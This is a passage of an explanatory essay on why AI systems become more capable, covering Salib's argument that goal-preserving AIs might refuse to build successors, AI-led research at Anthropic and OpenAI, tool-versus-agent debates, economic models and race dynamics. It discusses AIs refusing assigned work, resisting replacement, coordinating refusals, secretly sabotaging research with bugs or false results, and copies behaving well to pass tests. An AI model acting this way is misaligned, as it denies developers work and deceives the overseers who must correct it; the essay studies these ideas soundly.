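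But refusing may be risky too. Salib observes that when people develop better models, they are likely to stop running the obsolete ones, as Google did with its phrase-based translator. Suppose a scheduler that refuses to improve has a one-half chance of being replaced by a system that does not share its goal, and that improving removes this risk. Refusing is now worth only 0.3, so improving is the better choice if p is greater than 1/3.

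| Chance of replacement after a refusal | Chance of shared goals needed to make improving worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 17% |
| 90% | 7% |

These figures assume that the scheduler maximises the expected achievement of its present goal, and that a system with a different goal contributes nothing to that goal. They also assume that improving fully protects the scheduler from replacement, and that the firm's replacement would never share its goal.

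The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions about replacement. It goes back up to 2/3 if the firm is just as likely to replace an improved scheduler, because the value of improving then halves as well. It also goes back to 2/3 if the firm's replacement would be as capable as the scheduler's own successor and as likely to share the goal, which is quite plausible, since the firm wants the deliveries made. So the threat of replacement gives a system a reason to improve itself only if improving makes replacement less likely, or if the system expects to pass on its goal more reliably than its developer would.

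The size of the possible gain matters too, because the basic threshold is present achievement divided by the successor's achievement. The scheduler can't do better than succeed on every round, but an AI whose goal is to bend as much metal as possible has no such ceiling. If a successor would bend a hundred times as much, an expected-value maximiser should build it even with a 2% chance that it shares the goal. Salib's argument is therefore weaker for his own example, a paper-clip maximiser, than for systems that already do fairly well or are averse to risking their goals.

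Repeated improvement, however, supports his argument. If each upgrade has a 95% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal survives ten upgrades is just under 60%. A scheduler that starts at 0.6 would lose slightly by committing to all ten, even if they made it perfect.

### Upgrades that leave the goal alone

Some upgrades seem to carry little of this risk. When Salib posted a shorter version of his paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one commenter noted that people already improve themselves with medication and deliberate practice, mostly without disaster. The commenter would happily accept faster processors or more memory if their mind were uploaded to a computer. Small, safe changes like these could make the mind clever enough to check bigger ones.

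Another commenter suggested that an AI could run temporary copies of itself, delete each one after its task, and forbid copies of copies, so that none had time to drift far from the original's goals. A third mentioned better world models and narrow AI helpers.

Salib had anticipated some of this. If an AI wants metal that it has bent itself, a copy with the same goal wants metal that the copy has bent, so the two compete. Large groups, such as companies and governments, also behave in ways that their members don't intend. A system that wanted much better hardware might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice. A mind running at enormous speed would face such different opportunities and tradeoffs that its priorities might change.

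In the comments he agreed that some improvements carry less risk. He suggested limiting his argument to changes that could plausibly alter a system's goals in unplanned ways, and he thought the safer changes were less likely to transform what a system can do. This is a large concession, because elsewhere in the paper he accepts that people might reach superhuman AI by running millions of human-level systems and letting them coordinate freely. If so, copying alone could transform what AI can do, and a system that trusted its copies would have little reason to hesitate to make them.

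One objection is that an AI doesn't need a successor because it could change itself a little at a time, testing each change and keeping backups. Salib replies that what matters is whether the AI's present goals survive, not whether we call the result a successor or a modified self. If they don't survive, the changed system will want to keep its new goals and won't restore the backup.

That reply is convincing if the changed system controls the backup. But if AI1 keeps running while it tests a modified copy, it can still reject the copy. Suppose AI1 would catch half of all copies with the wrong goal and could then carry on at 0.6. With no threat of replacement, the threshold for improving falls from 2/3 to 1/2, or to 1/6 if AI1 would catch nine in ten. These catch rates could be hard to achieve, because a copy might behave well during the tests in order to pass them.

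Simple goals should also be easier to pass on to a successor. The scheduler can count a successor's completed rounds, whereas an AI whose goal concerns the quality of a city's public life would struggle to check whether another system has the same goal. Salib would answer that a trained system's real goal may differ from the simple one its developers wrote down. But a language agent may get much of its goal from written instructions, which it can give to a better model, although that model may interpret them differently.

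Finally, a system has a reason to protect its goals only if it cares what happens after the change. The scheduler might want today's round to succeed and not care about later ones. It would then have no objection if its developer offered to install new software overnight, whatever the new version might want. A system that does its tasks well without any lasting goal would have no reason to object either. Salib's argument therefore applies only to systems with fairly stable, long-term aims, which are also the systems with the most to gain from greater capability.

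### When improvement is assigned work

Today, people decide to build the next model and give parts of the work to the current one. They don't have to ask whether it wants a better successor, because it can do the work without wanting one. An agent can speed up a training run or find out why a new model scores poorly in much the same way as it does any other engineering task.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens AI's growing role in its own development to a promotion. New employees at Anthropic get tasks such as fixing a broken export button, more experienced ones find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February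 2025. We can't tell from that figure who decided what the code was for.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that comes closer to answering this. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, it uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 an AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no work at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

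So when Claude "leads" a piece of work, a person still sets the aim and supervises. Anthropic also compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Nearly all the work was already at AL3 or above, so a slightly generous threshold between "collaborates" and "leads" could shift much of it into "leads". The figure is good evidence that Anthropic delegates much more than it used to, but weak evidence of the exact share of work that Claude leads.

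OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI's next aim is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

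### Does AI-led research make progress faster?

A company can hand much of its research to AI without speeding up by the same amount. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest one task after another at their old pace, the whole programme would run only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to help people with the remaining work or make it unnecessary. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show how much research AI really automates or whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

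Until November 2026, Anthropic's published estimates mostly had AI less than doubling the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's August risk report, which described AI as making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version stated this with less certainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times. A similar document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

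A higher estimate then came from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment for the work, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

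The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the company's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or it may tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

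If we consider only released models, thezvi concedes, one could argue that there was a single jump with the Claude Mythos model and no lasting change in pace. The models that the public hasn't seen make that harder to believe.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but called this very uncertain and thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that few contributions were fully autonomous. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and faster individuals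 don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

The doubling calls for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which carries some weight because he had seen the unredacted data.

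Even if AI did double the pace of research, that alone would not be runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones that then do the same, faster each time. With no further speedup, developers would make two years' progress every year. The process would run away only if each gain in capability raised the pace again, by enough to make up for research getting harder. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the likely obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

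Progress at Anthropic has therefore not levelled off, although its models now do a lot of machine learning research. This suggests that while people assign the work, AI systems' preferences matter less than Salib hoped. If one model refused, the developer could retrain it, use another model or give the job to a person. Salib's prediction could still be right, since it was about what would happen if AI systems got to decide.

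A refusal would be harder to get around if many systems joined in. Salib thinks they might coordinate better than people do, because they could show each other their code or predict what identical copies would do. They might also resist secretly, by spoiling data, adding bugs or producing false results to mislead researchers. A supervisor has some chance of noticing this at AL4, but at AL5 the system would choose the problem, test its own solution and deploy it. If it didn't want a more capable successor, it could work on something else.

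## Why do developers build more capable systems when the systems themselves want nothing?

As long as people assign the work, their reasons for wanting a more capable system matter more than anything the system might prefer. Most are ordinary. Businesses want accurate translations, and a delivery firm will pay for software that plans its routes well. Such needs do not as clearly explain why developers would build systems that plan, act on their own and understand a great deal about the world, when many buyers would be happy with something simpler.

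Carlsmith assumes strong incentives exist to automate advanced capabilities in general, and asks whether those incentives extend to planning and strategic awareness. He thinks they might, because these abilities could be useful to buyers, come with the cheapest way of building something else, or appear as an unintended by-product.

### Useful, cheap or unplanned

Planning is most useful where trial and error is not an option. A company can't launch the same product a thousand times to see what works, so it needs to predict what each possible launch would lead to. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of many things people care about, including running experiments and pursuing political or military aims. Strategic awareness helps with the same tasks, since a system that negotiates for a company has to understand the other side and notice its own options. Even a system that only answers questions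 might work better if it could plan which data to examine and which lines of reasoning to follow.

Developers can end up with more capability than they need because the cheapest method produces it, which is the incentive behind Carlsmith's flammable tables. For example, a firm might want to automate hundreds of small office jobs, most of which provide little training data. The cheapest method might be to train one general planner with broad knowledge and adapt it to each job. The firm would then own a capable planner even if none of the jobs required one. Training on internet text has a similar effect. Developers want a model that writes well, but the model also learns about companies, computers and the people who run them.

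Developers may not know about a capability that arises as a by-product of training, whereas a carpenter knows that a wooden table can burn. Carlsmith suggests that a system trained hard enough to predict text might start making plans internally, and that its developers might be unable to tell. A system might also infer something strategically important from data that looked harmless to its developers.

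He expects planners mainly because they are useful, so he would take substantial comfort if they turned out not to be uniquely useful for the work people want done. He suggests that specialised systems may need less planning, as specialised factory workers do, and that the dangers of planners might lead developers to prefer other designs. Agents have spread commercially since he wrote, which counts against this hope, although he always expected the economy to include a wide variety of simpler systems alongside planners.

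### From advice to action

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI would probably resemble Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so they could keep the calculation and leave the action to people.

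The independent researcher Gwern Branwen disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay written before ChatGPT. The "want" in the title is figurative. His first argument is about what users want, and it starts with speed. Waiting for people slows down a trading system, just as it slows down AI-led research.

Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the software gets faster. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better program takes only one minute, removing the person saves half the time.

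Gwern illustrates how people become a hindrance with chess in which human players may consult programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, he writes, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess suits his argument unusually well, because a mistake can lose only a game and nobody disputes who won. He concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents elsewhere, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

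A tool's own advice might add to this pressure. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, describes asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources you control. The AI is one of those resources, and possibly the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. The advice adds pressure only if the system counts itself among those resources, which a chess program never does, and the person accepts the advice.

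Gwern was largely right about what users want. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of research on agents, cites a benchmark of realistic tasks that ran for hours and took an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes). A user who had to approve each of the 90 calls would lose much of the benefit. People who disagree about the dangers of AI often agree that agents are more useful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies are trying to build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who is much less worried that capable models will have goals of their own, also accepts that agents are more useful.

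### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's more ambitious claim is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful, because a system that can choose what to learn from will learn more. Suppose a program has to find the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. If someone picks the test doses at random, the program will need about a thousand tests. If it picks each dose itself, always halfway between the highest safe dose and the lowest toxic one, it will need ten. For simple problems like this one, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

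He extends the idea to almost every choice in building and running an AI system. A system might decide how long to work on a hard question, which settings to use in training, how to design a network or what experiment to run next. AlphaGo, for instance, first learned to predict the moves in human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional level to well beyond any human, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games.

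Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can't do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and enough time for its exploration to be worthwhile. He admits that agents are harder to build and may need far more computation to train.

A difficulty with this argument is that it defines "action" very broadly. Gwern includes attention mechanisms, which let a translation model focus on the most relevant words in a sentence. By that standard, some translation programs are already partly agents. His examples are good evidence that systems improve when they can choose how to compute and what to learn from, but weaker evidence that intelligence requires pursuing goals in the outside world, because a program can pick its next training photo without planning anything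 beyond that choice.

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), Barak denies that agents will be more intelligent than systems without goals. He observes that he is much weaker than a champion strongwoman, but stronger than her when he uses a forklift. The forklift supplies strength without having any goals, and he thinks a pretrained language model supplies intelligence in the same way to whichever person or program directs it.

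In a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak wrote that more than 99.9% of the computation used to train a model such as ChatGPT went into pretraining, where the model only learns to predict text. He treats training computation as the best measure of intelligence among models of the same general type, so he credits nearly all of a model's intelligence to the pretrained part, which has no goals. He calls the later training, which makes the model useful, the cherry on the cake.

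That share is now badly out of date for at least some models. Cursor, a programming software company, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training had used more computation than pretraining the base model. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that 85% of the computation went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says that part of this 85% was more pretraining on a large collection of code, so we can't count all of it as learning by acting.

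The shift extends beyond Cursor. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls 2018 to 2023 the era of scaling up pretraining and describes a massive shift since then toward reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes much of the recent progress to the computation a model uses while answering. This also fits Gwern's argument, since deciding how long to think is one of his examples.

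If SemiAnalysis is right, reinforcement learning has grown from a small final step into a large part of training. But Barak's picture of one model serving as the engine for many systems has held up well. Cursor built its agent on another company's model, and OpenAI apparently reused one of its own several times.

An experiment by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, helps separate what the two kinds of training contribute. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on tasks with many steps, mainly rewarding the final result. The trained models completed more tasks than the originals, even when both had many attempts at each task. This suggests that training did more than make the originals' occasional successes more frequent.

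The researchers then compared the next steps a model with four billion parameters took in identical situations before and after this training. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a puzzle about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it did better in about two thirds of situations in both tasks. After those mistakes, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original.

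Barak seems to be right about single steps, at least for these small models, because the pretrained model already chose them about as well as the model that had practiced acting. Gwern's view holds up better on whole tasks, where that practice improved the model's ability to recover from errors and keep going. A firm that pays for finished work has little reason to care whether that ability is called intelligence or usefulness.

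### Many services instead of one agent

Even if acting makes systems better, developers don't have to put all capability into one general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which capability grows through many systems that each do a bounded job. One of those jobs is developing new services, so the systems together could become extremely capable without any single agent having all the abilities. Gwern summarises Drexler as accepting the benefits of agency but arguing that narrow tools will still win economically. Drexler doesn't dismiss worries about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he writes that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

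But dividing the work does not necessarily remove the agent. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with several simple systems. One generates plans, another predicts how each plan would affect earnings, a third predicts whether a human panel would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into tasks. None of them has the goal of maximising the company's earnings, but together they maximise them. The arrangement still has the advantage that people could do some of the jobs, including the ethical check. Carlsmith thinks companies will find it increasingly costly to keep people involved as the other parts get faster, but Drexler disagrees.

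Bounded services can be much cheaper than autonomous agents. *LLMZero* (2026) used language models to choose strategies for training other models, which is one of the jobs Gwern expected agents to do. Its system followed a fixed workflow, with a structured prompt at each stage. The paper compared this system with an agent that organised its own work and had to carry its full conversation history into every decision. The agent's language model fees were 73 times as high. Autonomy may get cheaper, but a difference that large gives firms a good reason to keep their workflows fixed where they can.

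Most commercial use of agents so far falls between what Gwern and Drexler predicted. Customers buy systems that act, often for hours at a time, but these systems usually do a defined job and then stop. A human supervises even the research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic.

Composer 2.5 combines specialised and general AI. Cursor sells it for programming, so it looks like one of Drexler's specialised services, but it runs on a base model that other companies can adapt for different work. If many narrow products share a few general models, developers have an incentive to improve those models even though no customer buys all their abilities. Carlsmith's point about efficient methods probably explains more of this than his point about usefulness.

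### What might agents be worth to an economy?

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much a country might gain by moving from AI tools to agents. It compares a Tool World, where AI only helps people work and do research, with an Agent World, where AI systems can replace people in both and multiply as computing power allows.

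In both worlds, output (Y) depends on physical capital (K), technology (A) and labour. In Tool World only people (H) supply labour:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

In Agent World there are also N agents, each of which does the work of ω people:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

If there were as many agents as human workers, and each agent did one person's work, labour would double. Output would rise by about 57% with the same capital and technology.

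Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In the Tool World scenario, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In the Agent World scenario, AI systems become researchers themselves, so the research workforce can grow much faster than the human population. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware people buy, what it costs and how much of it each agent needs. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, falling hardware prices can also make the number of agents grow faster.

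Nobody knows the right values for many of these quantities, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo method. He drew 1,000 random combinations of values from ranges he thought possible and, for each combination, simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045. For example, an agent might do the work of one to ten people, and society might spend between 0.3% and 10% of its output on new computing hardware.

| Scenario in Sytsma's model | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
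|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year than Tool World. Sytsma's summary gives its economy as three times the size of Tool World's by 2045, while his detailed results give about 3.6 times. Both averages are well above what a typical run would produce. Two economies that grew at the mean rates for twenty years would differ by a factor of about 2.1, and at the median rates by about 1.7. The average is higher because growth is explosive in some runs, and in a few of these Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. Tool World does better in about 2% of runs, where agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

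Agent World's faster growth is close to an assumption, since the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition. Sytsma himself calls the result unsurprising. He also treats agents as perfect substitutes for human workers, although studies of current AI suggest that it often complements them. Tool World has only narrow AI systems, while the agents in Agent World match or exceed human ability in every area, so the 3.8 points measure the value of greater capability and autonomy together.

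Most importantly, Sytsma assumes that people have solved alignment and that the transition causes no serious disruption. He presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits, to be weighed against the risks. Even so, he finds that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other unmodelled benefits were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how much one dislikes risk. He considers this threshold fairly low, given that the risks include human extinction. The threshold counts only gains up to 2045, and a longer comparison would raise it.

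A developer also receives only part of what its system adds to the economy. Google, for example, didn't charge businesses more for neural translation, so its customers received much of the benefit. This makes the developer's incentive smaller than Sytsma's figures suggest. But a developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may keep building more capable systems when a cautious planner for the whole country would stop, especially if it fears that a rival will build them first.

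### When extra capability pays for itself

Cursor's pricing indicates more directly what customers will pay for. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivalled the coding ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a lower price. It ranked third on an index of coding agents, and second on both time and cost per task. A million tokens of its output cost $2.50, or $15 in a faster mode, which suggests that Cursor expects some customers to pay six times as much to wait less.

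A cheap specialised model can therefore compete with a leading general one, at least in programming. Barak observed in 2023 that small, well-tuned chatbots could compete reasonably well with models that had at least ten times as many parameters. This weakens the incentive to build the largest possible model but doesn't remove it. Cursor, for example, is working with SpaceXAI to train a significantly larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total computation.

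Falling prices may be part of the reason. Epoch AI argues in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops rapidly over time. A developer whose models stay at the same level will probably have to keep cutting its prices. To avoid that, it needs to offer a model that can do things cheaper models can't yet do.

For a customer, the price of the model may matter less than the cost of checking its work. Suppose a law firm pays a clerk $40 to summarise a batch of court records. An agent could try first, using a million tokens, which would cost at most $2.50 at Composer's standard price. Someone then checks the summary, and if it is wrong, the clerk does the job. We assume the check catches every failure.

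| Cost of checking one batch | Success rate above which the agent saves money |
|---|---|
| $5 | 19% |
| $10 | 31% |
| $20 | 56% |
| $30 | 81% |

If checking the agent's work costs as much as the clerk, even a perfect agent isn't worth using. Halving the price of tokens would lower each of these thresholds by only about three percentage points, while halving the cost of a $20 check would lower its threshold by 25 points. So the law firm would pay more for an agent whose work it can check quickly, or safely leave unchecked, than for one that is just cheaper. Programming suits agents for the same reason, since programmers can often test code automatically.

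Current agents manage budgets poorly, which matters for this calculation. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five leading agents could predict how much more of their budget a task would need and warn the user when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Stronger agents were only somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general strength and budget awareness. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* observes that cost and safety often have little to do with accuracy but can dominate decisions about deployment. A developer can raise its model's test scores without making the model much more attractive to a firm like this one.

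### Abilities with and without a buyer

Developers have the strongest incentive to build abilities that customers can recognise in the finished work. Customers will pay for a system that completes longer jobs, recovers from its own errors and needs less supervision, and developers can reward all of these in training by checking the result. Developers also have an incentive to build models with broad knowledge and quick learning, because the same general model can serve many customers and these abilities make it cheaper to adapt.

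The push toward capability is weaker for abilities that the final result doesn't reveal. In one of Zhu and colleagues' training runs, the average reward for whole programming tasks rose by 0.331 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097. That trade is reasonable if an agent can correct its mistakes later, but it would be a bad one for an agent that moves money or deletes database records, because a single wrong step may be irreversible. Lin and colleagues found that agents can learn to be more aware of their budgets, so developers could probably fix some of these weaknesses if customers insisted. But developers have to measure a weakness before they can fix it, and most people measure an agent's costs only after it has finished.

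Developers produce some abilities that no customer wants as a side effect of building the ones customers do want. A delivery firm would pay for a scheduler that can replan its rounds when a road closes. It has no use for one that can work out how the firm might shut it down, or what it could do with access to more computers. But if the cheapest good scheduler is a general model trained on internet text, it may well be able to do both.

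## Does competition make the push hard to resist?

A developer may build a more capable system mainly because it expects a rival to build one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress might speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan. Few people have more influence over the pace of AI, yet they asked the US government for help instead of slowing down on their own.

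### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their work on capability or advance it. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each firm, counting both profit and safety, with A's number first.

| | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A advances | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B holds back, firm A gets 4 by advancing and 3 by holding back. If B advances, A gets 2 by advancing and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by advancing, and the same is true of B. So both advance and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm in this position can go ahead even if it sincerely wishes everyone would slow down.

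A penalty of more than 1 on advancing reverses the result. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm whose rival restrains gets 2.5 by advancing and 3 by restraining. If its rival advances, it gets 0.5 by advancing and 1 by restraining. So both firms restrain, and neither incurs the penalty. A firm therefore has good reason to ask for a penalty on itself, provided its rival faces the same one. If only A faces it, A restrains, B advances, and A gets 1, less than the 2 it would get with no penalty. The penalty must be larger if enforcement is unreliable. If a regulator catches only one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 4.

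In practice, the penalty could be a fine, a ban on training or using a model, or liability for the harm it does. A reward of more than 1 for restraint would work as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), claims that the labour market already supplies something like this reward. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

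Anthropic has more influence of this kind when it is ahead, but Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this induces rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. In terms of the game, Anthropic may increase the reward for restraint but also leave a firm worse off if it is the only one to show restraint.

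### Restraint without a penalty

Developers decide again with every new model, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each firm restrains for as long as the other does, and after any breach both advance for good. Let δ be the chance that there is another round. A firm that keeps restraining can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ), while one that breaks the arrangement can expect 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint gives the higher total if δ is greater than 1/2, even without a regulator.

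The threshold rises if breaches take time to discover. A firm that can advance for four rounds before its rival notices will hold back only if δ is above about 0.84. Firms therefore have to be able to check on each other. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026, when it proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company thought a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

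The arrangement also fails if a developer can win for good by advancing in one round, because the loser then has no later chance to respond. Some people expect recursive self-improvement to produce a permanent lead like this. If they are right, or if developers merely believe they are, the situation is closer to a single race than to a repeated game.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model such a race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

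A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.4 and 1.1, and enmity is 1. If the leader takes every precaution, its safety level is 1 and its score is 0.4. The weaker team can beat that with a safety level just under 0.7, and it would rather have a 70% chance of success than let the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where its rival can't overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, the same leader could choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster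 would fall to 40%.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

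The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2, so the range of possible capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and so does a smaller μ, because cutting corners then does more to decide the race. More teams usually make disaster more likely too, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

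Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and that full information is usually the most dangerous case. One exception is a race between two teams with μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, where the risk is 42% if each team knows both teams' capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own.

This seems to count against openness between developers. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved over time. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace development. In the race model, such figures could make things worse by showing a company exactly how far behind it is.

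That worry is probably smaller than it looks. Developers already publish their test scores, so they are not completely ignorant of each other's capability, and the other two columns of the table differ by nine points at most. The model also leaves out agreements. Knowing a rival's capability may tempt a firm to cut corners, but restraint in the repeated game depends on finding out whether the rival has kept its promise. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that teams could build trust and agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately.

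The model also assumes that precautions always slow development. But weak precautions can slow it too, if a security failure forces a company to stop training, as happened to OpenAI in 2026.

### Handing over work without any system seeking power

Competition affects the users of AI as well as its developers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tries to take it. Firms, individuals and governments would each have good reasons to hand a little more of that influence to AI.

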